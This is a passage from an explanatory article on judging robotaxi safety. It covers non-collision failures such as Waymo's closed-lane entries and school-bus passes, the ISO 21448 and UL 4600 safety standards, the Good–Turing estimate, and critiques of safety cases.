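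Many failures don't appear in crash counts because they end without a collision. Waymo reported no collisions in the US 101 entries or the incidents behind the school-bus citations. If one in 1,000 illegal passes of a school bus injured a child, 20 passes would have a 98% chance of causing no injuries, but they would still be good evidence of a danger that grows with the fleet. Crash counts also exclude harm without contact, such as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

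In June 2026, CNN identified hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights, driving into oncoming traffic and coming within inches of pedestrians. Waymo said it was working on some of the problems, according to Scripps News. The incidents show which situations need attention, but CNN's total, like Tesla's crash count, doesn't show how often human drivers do the same things over the same distance.

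Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles, not on "a single viral video". That is good advice for deciding whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far, but not for deciding whether to let the cars onto freeways, because a few cases of cars entering closed lanes are more informative for that decision than millions of miles on city streets.

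Extra traffic could also offset some of the benefit. A robotaxi service with an injury-crash rate 82% below that of human drivers would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. That seems unlikely, even with many empty trips.

### Arguing for safety in situations nobody has listed

Since a developer can't drive enough miles to prove that each release is safe, it also has to argue from its design and testing, and two voluntary standards describe how. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards caused by inadequate design rather than malfunction, including confident but wrong forecasts. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

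The developer deals with known hazards by improving the system or restricting where it may drive. The developer must also search for unknown hazards, for example by driving in varied conditions, simulating unusual combinations and analysing what could trigger an error. It then argues that the remaining risk is below a target it has justified, and keeps watching for new hazards after release.

The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, uses the number of surprises seen only once to estimate the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind. If test drivers log 500 surprises and 60 of them are each the only one of their kind, that chance is about 60 / 500, or 12%. The estimate does not measure how dangerous the new kind will be. It also assumes that future driving will resemble the test driving, so it is least reliable when a fleet moves to a new city.

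UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that links claims about safety to evidence. The developer must address each item in the standard's long lists of hazards and common mistakes or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard also requires an independent assessment and safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether a claim still holds in use. If the developer claims that its cars stay out of closed lanes, each time a car enters one counts against the claim, whether or not anyone is hurt. Neither standard sets a maximum crash rate or a minimum test distance.

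Critics of safety cases, including Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, worry that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will mostly find evidence that it is. For example, after a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that those preparing its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent assessor can help, but has to work largely from the developer's evidence and can overlook a hazard that the developer failed to list.

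Waymo says that before it releases a new configuration, it prepares a safety case to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its safety page describes the process but not the thresholds that a release must meet, so outsiders can't check how demanding they are. Waymo also argues that its low crash rates build confidence in this process as the company expands into new areas. There is reason not to rely on that argument, because Waymo judged its cars ready for freeways and they then repeatedly drove into closed lanes.
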